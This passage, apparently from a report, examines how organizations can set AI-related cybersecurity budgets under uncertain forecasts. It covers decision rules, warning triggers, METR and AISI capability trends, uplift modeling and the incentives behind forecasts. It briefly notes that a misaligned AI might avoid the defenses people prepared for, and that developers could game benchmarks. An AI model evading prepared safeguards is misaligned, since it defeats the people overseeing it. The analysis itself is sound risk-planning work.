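This lets the most alarming forecaster set the budget. The theorem doesn't specify which forecasts belong in the set, and a board that leaves some out is again judging how likely they are to be right. A board that leaves nothing out has to allow for a *p* of 100 percent. It then follows an older rule, from the statistician Abraham Wald, and compares only the worst outcomes, which are £30 million if it invests and £100 million if it waits. It would pay up to £80 million for the defense even if every forecaster put the chance of an attack at one in a million.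 Preparing for the worst can justify almost any spending in this way, and any spending at all if the possible loss has no limit, as in the debate over fat tails. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, warns that planning for everything the laws of science allow may be "uselessly over conservative".

### Minimizing regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different rule, *minimax regret*. Regret is the difference between what a choice cost and what the best choice would have cost, given what happened. The company picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

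| | Regret if the attack comes early | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 0 | £10 million | £10 million |
| Wait | £70 million | 0 | £70 million |

Under this rule, the company invests whatever the forecasts are, even if they put *p* between 5 and 10 percent, where waiting is cheaper on average. The rule makes most sense for someone who knows nothing about the probabilities, but the company knows something about them. It could instead calculate regret from the expected costs under each forecast. It would then wait if the forecasts put *p* between 5 and 10 percent and invest if they put it between 5 and 40 percent.

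Another odd feature of minimax regret is that an option the company rejects can change its decision. Suppose it could also move its whole business onto new online systems, which would earn £90 million if no early attack came and lose £200 million if one did. If no attack came, its regret would now be £100 million for investing and £90 million for waiting, because it would have missed that profit. The largest regrets become £100 million for investing, £90 million for waiting and £170 million for the move, so the company waits, although it would have bought the defense if the move had not been available.

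The table shows the most the company would pay for the same defense under each rule, in millions of pounds.

| Rule | *p* between 5% and 10% | *p* between 5% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two forecasts | 6 | 18 |
| Minimax regret, using the forecasts | 6 | 18 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 8 | 32 |
| Minimax regret, ignoring the forecasts | 40 | 40 |
| Worst outcome only | 80 | 80 |

If the defense costs £10 million and *p* could be as high as 40 percent, all five rules lead to buying it. The company therefore needs to choose a rule only if its forecasts are all fairly low or the defense is expensive.

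### How wrong the forecast can be

The engineer Ben-Haim developed *info-gap theory* for people who have a best estimate but don't know how far off it might be. They decide the worst result they could accept, then work out how wrong the estimate can be before each choice falls short of it. The choice that tolerates the largest error is the most *robust*.

Suppose the company's best estimate of *p* is 7.5 percent and it can accept an expected cost of £15 million. Waiting meets that limit as long as *p* is no more than 15 percent, and investing meets it up to 25 percent, so investing is more robust. If the company can accept only £11 million, investing fails even if the estimate is exactly right, while waiting works up to 11 percent. The two options are equally robust at a limit of £12.5 million. Oddly, a tighter limit on expected cost favors going without the defense. But a company that would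 go bankrupt if it lost more than £50 million should invest at any *p*, because only the defense guarantees that it survives.

Ben-Haim thinks the answer should depend on what the decision-maker needs. He also argues that the robust choice is often more likely to succeed, even though the method doesn't use probabilities. With the £15 million limit, investing succeeds whenever waiting does, and also when *p* is between 15 and 25 percent. Investing is therefore at least as likely to succeed as waiting, whatever anyone believes about *p*.

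The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich disputes the whole approach in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*. He calls its robustness "inherently local", because the analyst works outward from an estimate that may be badly wrong, and he considers the method a relabeled version of Wald's rule. Ben-Haim replies that a choice which tolerates very large errors is robust far from the estimate too, and that Wald's rule requires a known worst case, which info-gap does not. The dispute doesn't affect this company, because the limits of 15 and 25 percent stay the same whatever its estimate is. It would matter for a defense that fails if the estimate is slightly wrong but works if it is very wrong, because info-gap would rate that defense as barely robust. A more practical worry is that a board can often get the answer it wants by changing what it calls acceptable.

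### Testing a plan against many futures

*Robust decision making*, a method from RAND, aims to improve decisions rather than predictions (Lempert 2025, *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*). Analysts run a plan through a computer model many times under different assumptions and look for the conditions in which the plan fails. They then change the plan and test it again.

Suppose the company is also unsure how large the loss would be. It considers values of *p* of 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent and undefended losses of £50 million, £100 million, £200 million and £400 million, which makes 16 possible futures. The defense still costs £10 million and prevents 80 percent of the loss. Investing has the lower expected cost in ten of the 16 futures. In the other six, its expected cost is at most £8 million higher than that of waiting. Waiting has an expected cost at least £22 million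 higher than investing in the six futures where *p* multiplied by the loss is £40 million or more, and £118 million higher in the worst of them. The company can therefore focus on investigating whether *p* multiplied by the loss is likely to be that high. It might also look for a better plan, such as a cheap first stage now and the rest if a warning sign appears.

The results depend on which futures the analysts include. If they had tried chances of 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent, investing would have been the better choice in only three of 16 futures. Counting futures means treating them as equally likely, which brings back the probabilities the method was meant to avoid. The method is better for finding a plan's weaknesses than for choosing a plan.

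### RAND's advice on AI timelines

In their RAND review of AI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues take a similar approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They start with a common argument for planning around short timelines. The harm could be severe if AGI comes in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, but if they prepare and it comes in 2050, they will only have trained experts and built testing programs earlier than necessary.

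But preparation has drawbacks too, and they are easy to overlook because they are spread out and come later. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go to a present one. Badly designed rules can favor large companies over startups and get in the way of using AI for defense, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone could defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

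Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with investments that pay off in every scenario. For a government, these include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it is not. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state their assumptions about timelines openly and revisit them as evidence comes in.

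They would base security decisions on what AI systems have demonstrated, without waiting for wide use. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so evaluators need access before its release. They add that a new capability may not help attackers much if practical barriers remain. They also say that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building a testing program too early.

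This last point is the same kind of argument they had just warned about. It is reasonable for something as cheap as a testing program, but it weakens as the price rises. In the company's case, a £1 million measure that prevented £80 million of the loss would be worth buying if *p* were above 1.25 percent, while a £30 million measure with the same effect would need a *p* above 37.5 percent.

### Signals that come too late

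A *trigger* is an observable event that a defender chooses in advance as the signal to start, raise or review spending. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for rethinking any assumption of long timelines: AI systems can independently complete software projects of several weeks, or AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

They doubt that triggers should set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. It is hard to choose a threshold in advance, people argue about its meaning when AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. These are good reasons to let people decide what to do, but a review takes time, and a trigger is useful only if:

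time between the signal and the threat ≥ time to decide + lead time

By this test, a demonstration by a leading developer often comes too late. Open models trail leading ones by only four to seven months. If the water company from the earlier examples waited for a leading model to show the dangerous skill, criminals using open models might have that skill more than a year before the new pump controllers were ready. A hospital group with a six-month program might finish just in time if its board decided quickly.

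A signal can be worth waiting for even if it sometimes comes late. If the company with the £10 million defense buys it only after a warning, an early attack costs £30 million in total when the warning comes in time and £100 million when it doesn't. If *p* is 20 percent and the warning comes in time for 80 percent of attacks, the average cost is £8.8 million, compared with £14 million for investing at once. If false alarms also led the company to buy the defense in half of the cases with no early attack, the average would rise to £12.8 million. If *p* is 40 percent and there are no false alarms, waiting costs less on average than investing at once only if the warning comes in time for at least 79 percent of attacks.

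If a defense takes a long time to build, defenders have to start on it in response to signals from much weaker AI. One common measure of AI capability is a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) uses a trend in which time horizons double about every seven months, and a danger threshold of 2^20 seconds, or about 290 hours. The table gives the time horizon at which a defender would have to act to be ready when AI reaches 290 hours. It also includes a doubling time of 3.5 months because progress has since sped up.

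| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 161 hours | 89 hours |
| 18 months | 49 hours | 8 hours |
| 3 years | 8 hours | 14 minutes |

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.5 months, a defender with a three-year project would have to start when AI reaches 14-minute tasks to finish before it reaches 290-hour ones. AI models had passed 14 minutes before Bova's paper appeared, so this defender can no longer wait for a signal and must either start on the basis of a forecast or accept that the project may be late. Success on 8-hour tasks may also be weak evidence that AI will ever manage 290-hour ones, so early triggers probably bring more false alarms.

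AI developers face the same problem. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call it an *evidence dilemma*, because work on protections against severe harm has to begin before there is clear evidence of the dangerous capability. They propose to time this work by forecasts of when a model will reach a set capability threshold, and they favor protections that a developer can add quickly to its current systems. They assume that AI will not make a sudden large advance without a large increase in computing power or research effort, but they set no limit on how fast it might improve over time. If AI speeds up AI research, a developer might see every warning sign in the expected order and still have very little time to respond.

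### What early warning costs

The tests that produce these signals cost more as AI improves. Bova finds that a test task that takes a person twice as long typically costs twice as much to run. In the model, a full evaluation includes tasks ranging from those the AI completes 90 percent of the time to those it completes 10 percent of the time. As the AI improves, this range moves toward longer tasks, so the cost of a full evaluation doubles every seven months. An evaluation that cost $10,000 at the start of 2025 would cost about $3.8 million five years later. The model excludes staff costs and any fall in the price of running AI.

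Bova then simulates evaluators who cannot afford the full test and drop the hardest tasks first. Some use a common type of score based on the share of tasks an AI solves, which Bova adjusts to give harder tasks more weight. On a tight budget, they notice the dangerous capability late or never, because they have dropped the tasks that would have revealed it. Others estimate the time horizon by fitting a curve to how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and they notice the capability on time even after large budget cuts.

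This makes early warning look cheaper than it probably is. The simulated AI's success rate follows the same kind of curve that the second group fits. Bova also gives all the simulated curves the same slope, although the slopes in the real data vary a lot. A real AI that does well on one-day tasks might do unexpectedly well or badly on two-week ones, so evaluators who leave out the long tasks to save money are again relying on a forecast.

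### Pricing imagined disasters

A defender can apply these rules only to threats someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that no one has identified many of the possible harms from advanced AI, partly because people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst possible. It proposes that an agency write a detailed story of a disaster and ask insurance underwriters to estimate its probability and the losses. The agency would combine these estimates with what it knows from real events, publish the story and the new total, and then start on another story.

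The American government's terrorism insurance program already does something similar. One of its exercises described a car bomb spreading radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. The program asked insurers for the likely property damage, lost business and workers' medical claims. These questions were mainly about losses, whereas the underwriters in Carpenter and colleagues' plan would also have to supply a probability.

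Their mathematical model gives the average error of an analyst who doesn't use the process:

underestimate = (1 − chance of thinking of the disaster anyway) × yearly frequency × average loss

Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost £50 million. An analyst with a 20 percent chance of thinking of it would underestimate the expected yearly loss by £400,000 on average. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters separate, so that the underwriters can give a frightening but implausible story a very low probability. This helps only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers, because the process can exaggerate the danger if both groups are too anxious.

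The stories may be more useful for setting a security budget than the probabilities. A good story shows the steps that lead to the disaster, including any at which someone could have stopped it, and a defender can spend money on stopping it at those points. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. A government that had worked through this story could arrange for suspicious requests to the model to trigger checks on laboratories.

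However, the process can't supply a tested probability. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no reality check" on an estimate for an event that hasn't happened. They assume that the underwriters' errors cancel out on average, but more stories won't correct a bias that all the underwriters share. In their basic model, they also assume that the decision-maker cares only about average losses and that disasters are independent, although an attack on a power grid could also disrupt transport and banks. Some disasters will remain unimagined, and a long list of priced stories could make an agency too confident that it has covered everything.

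Publishing the stories is also risky because it can change what happens. Attackers may learn from them, and a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions that people had prepared for, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private. They also warn against adopting the strictest possible regulation just because someone has imagined the end of the world. If the underwriters disagree about a story's probability, the company still has only a range, such as 5 to 40 percent, and has to choose a decision rule, though it may have a better idea of what it could lose.

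## How good the forecasts are

Every decision rule needs numbers, even if only a range such as 5 to 40 percent. Forecasters usually produce them in two stages. They first extend a trend in what AI can do to estimate when attackers will have a given skill, then estimate how much damage attackers would do with it. Forecasters have a short but informative record on the first stage and almost none on the second.

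### Trends in what AI can do

METR, a nonprofit, publishes the best-known trend in AI capability. It estimates each model's time horizon from tasks that skilled people were timed doing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

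A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gave the same rate and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) took up a sizable share of developers' computing power. Growth had not slowed by November 2026.

Measurements of single models are much less precise than the trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the current rate, AI takes about 13 months to get from 5 hours to 66, so this measurement could not show whether the model was level with another or a year ahead. The range was so wide because METR had too few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its updated set contained relatively few tasks that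 the newest models failed. Longer tasks are expensive to add because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost more than a million dollars.

A 27-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that person is a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons for other valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and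 October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A computer can also check whether many hacking attempts succeeded, so the faster progress may extend to hacking.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then significantly exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

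The size of an improvement between models depends on the tasks used to measure it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 15 to 30 percent on the medium challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. A forecaster could use these results to argue for a fourfold improvement, a twofold one or none.

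### The test network that fell early

AISI also builds imitation company networks and lets AI models attack them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a network with a series of planted vulnerabilities. AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which had stronger protection and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

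On December 1 AISI announced that two models had solved its hardened cyber range. Each had to take administrator control of the research section of a fictional company's network, starting with a connection but no login details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

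If every attempt has the same chance of success, 12 successes out of 12 imply a chance of at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But that figure applies only to the test, in which AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, and one important Windows defense was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Zero Energy therefore measured some of the middle steps of an attack, under conditions that favored the attacker. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which could provide an estimate for the missing first step.

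There is less evidence about the water company's pump controls. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an earlier AISI test network with industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed almost nothing about its ability to attack the equipment.

### From a skill to a loss

No trend in capability contains a figure in pounds or dollars. To get one, Murray and colleagues proposed a method with six steps in December 2025, and a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For a criminal group that attacks small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, the steps are as follows:

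1. Describe the attacker, the target and the method of attack.
2. Split the risk into four factors: the number of groups, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using reports on past attacks.
4. Choose a test of AI capability whose results could indicate how much AI would help.
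5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task in that test. The increase is called *uplift*.
6. Combine the experts' ranges by computer to get a range of possible yearly losses.

Because the factors in a loss estimate are multiplied together, a small increase in each produces a large increase in the total. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $165,000. The expected loss is $8.25 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the loss is about five times as large, or $41.8 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who sets all four factors 30 percent too high gets a loss 2.9 times the true figure.

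For the fourth step, the researchers used two tests. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. When they ran the models in October 2025, the best AI systems could solve about 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. Neither test measures how well AI can deceive people, although many attacks begin with deception. The experts had to guess how skill at puzzles would carry over.

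The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario, discussed them with the others, and then revised them. They agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the figure without AI.

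The way a range becomes an average also matters. For quantities, the study uses this formula:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert's best guess is 100 attackers, but the number could be as low as 50 or as high as 600. The average is 175, because the high end pulls it up. If another expert has the same best guess but a range from 50 to 150, the average is 100, and the estimate of total risk is 43 percent lower.

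The study's nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, more than nine people could provide, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts to supply the rest. AI raised the expected loss in seven scenarios and appeared to lower it in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. The researchers suspect that the apparent reductions arose partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the estimates without AI. The simulated experts also predicted that the AI of the time would sometimes hinder skilled attackers.

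The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but a board could still use the model's structure. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, so a defense that only lowers the chance of success leaves the board exposed to growth in the number of attacks. The method's predictions are also much easier to prove wrong than a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase attacks. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, its builders know they have to fix something.

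Regulators have begun to ask for such estimates, although there is no settled method for making them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, notes that the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI calls for "state of the art" risk modeling but doesn't define it. Nuclear engineers can usually list the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system. Existing methods for pricing cyber risk have a related weakness, because they assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly.

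### Simulated experts

In the *Delphi method*, which RAND developed in the 1950s, researchers ask experts for separate estimates, show them an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and let them revise. A study usually takes three to four months. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the newest models at the end of a study may have twice the time horizon of those the experts assessed at the start.

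In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts and organizer of a Delphi panel with AI models. They first tested this on known numbers. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. Panels made up of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other systems' average score. The panels lost most of their accuracy when the names of the systems and the benchmark were hidden, so they were using what they knew about the systems.

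It is harder to tell whether language models can estimate things that nobody can check. In an earlier study, two panels of human experts estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with help from AI, given a 25 percent chance without it. The two panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5. For the most capable AI in the study, estimates from human and simulated panels ranged from 38 to 82 percent. Because the probabilities of the steps in an attack are multiplied together, the choice of panel for this one step could more than double the expected loss.

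The simulated panels did worst on counts, such as the number of attackers, and on extrapolation. In the December 2025 cyber study, their probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the panels'. Lorenz and Fritz found a similar weakness in a study of sea-level rise, where both AI models gave about half the human estimate for 2050 under strong warming. This weakness matters for security budgets, which depend heavily on counts and on forecasts of abilities that no AI has yet shown.

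The AI panelists are also overconfident. In the benchmark tests, the true score fell within their stated range in only 39 to 80 percent of cases. Panelists that run on the same AI model also converge quickly, differing by an average of 2.4 points before discussion and 0.5 afterwards. Different AI models still differed by 4.4 points. A board that uses this method should therefore run it with several models and treat the disagreement between them as the better sign of uncertainty.

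The main advantage of using simulated experts is that anyone can inspect and repeat the process. One ransomware question was about the loss from victims who pay. The briefing gave a 30 percent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, which would have cut the expected loss by 70 percent. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning and asked again with clearer wording, and GPT-5.1's answers then stayed within 6 percent of the human ones. In a human study, correcting the mistake would have meant bringing the panel back together.

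### The record

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that AI models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94 percent by September.

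METR's researchers underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October, it concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. The true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

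The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, later judged that it had made the opposite error by expecting AI to advance too quickly. Its April 2025 model gave a median date of 2027 to 2028 for AI that could take over all of a leading company's coding. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the date to 2032. The group attributed most of the change to better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less of it to events in the world. During 2026 it moved its dates slightly earlier.

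Longer-range forecasts have an even weaker record. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 95 older predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had already failed. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in one year, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labor moved 48 years closer, to 2116.

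Eighteen months of mostly fast progress is a poor test of forecasting skill. A forecaster who always predicted faster progress than everyone else would have scored well on Todd's questions without knowing anything about AI. The forecasts also share a cause, so a dozen correct ones are much weaker evidence of skill than a dozen independent successes. A single missed prediction also doesn't show how large the error was. AISI's forecast about Zero Energy would have been right if the first model to solve it had appeared in January 2027.

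Government warnings about cyberattacks are harder to score. The NCSC wrote in its assessment of the period to 2027 that AI would "almost certainly" shorten the time between when a vulnerability is disclosed and when attackers use it, which was already down to days. British analysts use that phrase for probabilities of about 95 percent or more, so one could check over many forecasts whether they are right that often. But the forecast doesn't include the size of the reduction. It would be true if the time fell from five days to four or from five days to an hour, and the two would require very different budgets.

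### Which errors would have changed a budget

An error in a forecast date matters mostly if it changes whether the threat arrives before a defender has had the lead time it needs to prepare. Suppose a threat becomes serious when AI can complete cyber tasks 16 times as long as today's. That requires four doublings, which would take 32 months at the doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, or 19 months at the one it estimated in February 2026. The table shows how much spare time a defender would have.

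| Lead time | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26 months to spare | 13 months to spare |
| 24 months | 8 months to spare | 5 months late |
| 36 months | 4 months late | 17 months late |

The error is 13 months in every row, but it reverses the decision only in the second, where the defender thought there was time to wait but was already late. With a lead time of 36 months, the defender should have started at once under either estimate, though the longer gap would justify spending more on temporary protection.

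The AI Futures Project revised its forecast by enough to change whether most security projects would finish in time. Someone who began a three-year project in April 2025 would probably have expected to finish too late under the first model, but years early under the second. The whole distribution would have been a steadier guide than the median. After the revision, the project's Eli Lifland still gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, and a 10 percent chance that it would not do so before 2085. A three-year security project that began in December 2025 would end in December 2028, so its risk of finishing late remained above 10 percent.

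The Zero Energy result probably leaves the water company less time than its security program needs. AISI thinks that models with published weights may have comparable cyber skills in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If the company's 18-month program began in December 2026, it would finish in about June 2028. The hospital group's six-month program, started at the same time, would finish in June 2027 and might be in time. The NCSC now advises organizations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It also advises them to remove unnecessary internet access and install security updates within hours. These measures take much less time than installing new pump controllers, so they are worth having even if the 2027 forecast is off by a year.

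Errors about damage can be much more expensive. The water company's program would save £1 million if it worked for the full three years, so seven months of its protection are worth about £190,000. The most the company should pay drops from £500,000 to £150,000 if there are 70 percent fewer attacks than the board assumed, and rises to £5 million if total losses are ten times higher, a gap similar to the one between human and simulated experts.

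The board had also assumed that 40 percent of attacks would succeed. Zero Energy suggests that this could be too low for some of the steps, but it does not show how much difference an alert security team would make. The ceiling is £250,000 if 20 percent of attacks succeed and £1 million if 80 percent do. Running the test another hundred times would barely narrow that range. The board would probably learn more from a single series of attempts against a network with active defenders.

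The exact skill that AI gains can also matter more than the date, because a board that has the date right could still buy the wrong defense. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by Epoch AI, found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. If AI is mainly better at exploiting published flaws, a company can protect itself by installing updates faster. If AI is also much better at finding unknown flaws, no update will exist when the attack comes, so the company needs isolated networks, monitoring and backups.

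### What forecasters stand to gain

AI developers have the best information about what is coming, but also strong reasons to present it selectively. Investors reward signs of rapid progress, while evidence of danger can bring regulation, so it is hard to say which way a developer's forecast is biased. In Todd's scoring, company leaders were slightly too optimistic but still more accurate than the superforecasters, who had less at stake, so a board that ignored the leaders because of their interests would have done worse.

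Outsiders often depend on developers for evidence. Anthropic gave METR access to unreleased results and staff interviews, but it kept the right to remove confidential information and took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic said the details could help other companies move faster. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Readers of METR's report must therefore rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like. METR's independence probably still mattered. When Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, METR treated their answers as very weak evidence.

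METR gets most of its money from private philanthropy but also receives free computing credits from the major AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Developers can influence the results more directly by training their models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one stretch of METR's earlier chart rested on only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises of kinds described in a public list. A developer could train a model to do better at such tasks without improving it as much at other work. Sarma and colleagues describe another case, in which OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The public learned this only on the day OpenAI announced one of its scores.

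Security vendors benefit from high forecasts because customers who expect more attacks buy more protection. Employees of Cisco, which sells security products, co-wrote the December 2025 cyber study. Its estimates may still be sound, and outside researchers can more easily challenge them because the study sets out its method and assumptions. A board should be more wary of a vendor that gives only a frightening total. The board can ask which step in the attack the vendor's product blocks and how much blocking that step would reduce the total.

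Government agencies don't profit from sales, but they probably get more blame for failing to predict an attack than for warning of one that never happens. This gives them a reason to warn too often, though their warnings can still be right. In April 2026 the UK government told business leaders to plan for a rapid increase in AI capabilities over the next year, and the Zero Energy result came less than eight months later.

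### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast of AI progress can affect the progress it predicts. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chipmakers then planned around the prediction, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as Sarma and colleagues recount. METR's chart may have a similar effect. Developers compete for the highest point on it, and investors have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centers partly in the hope that its trend will continue.

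Security forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. In the earlier example of two companies with linked networks, each does best by making the same choice as the other. If each believes a forecast that the other will stay unprotected, neither buys protection, and the forecast comes true. The NCSC predicted that by 2027 there would almost certainly be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI threats and a large number that are more vulnerable. Some companies may have less reason to protect themselves if they expect their suppliers to be among the more vulnerable.

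A forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose forecasters say that 40 of 100 hospital groups will suffer a serious attack next year if nothing changes. Half of the groups then buy protection that stops 80 percent of such attacks. The 50 unprotected groups suffer 20 attacks and the 50 protected groups suffer 4, for a total of 24. The forecast now looks far too high, and a finance director could cite that as a reason to cut the security budget, even though the forecast was right about what would have happened without the spending.

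Forecasters can make this mistake less likely by giving separate predictions for defenders who act and defenders who don't. In the example, they would have predicted attacks on 40 percent of unprotected groups and 8 percent of protected ones, and both predictions would have come true. Real records are harder to interpret because, as with Cyber Essentials, the groups that buy protection were probably more careful to begin with. Attackers may also turn to the unprotected groups, which would raise the share attacked above 40 percent and make the original warning look too low.

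A government that subsidizes protection could deal with the first of these problems by offering the subsidy to a random half of the applicants a year before the rest. The two halves would be about equally careful, so the difference between them would show how well the protection works. If attackers moved from the protected half to the unprotected half, the comparison would still exaggerate the benefit to the country.

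## How people respond to stated probabilities in experiments

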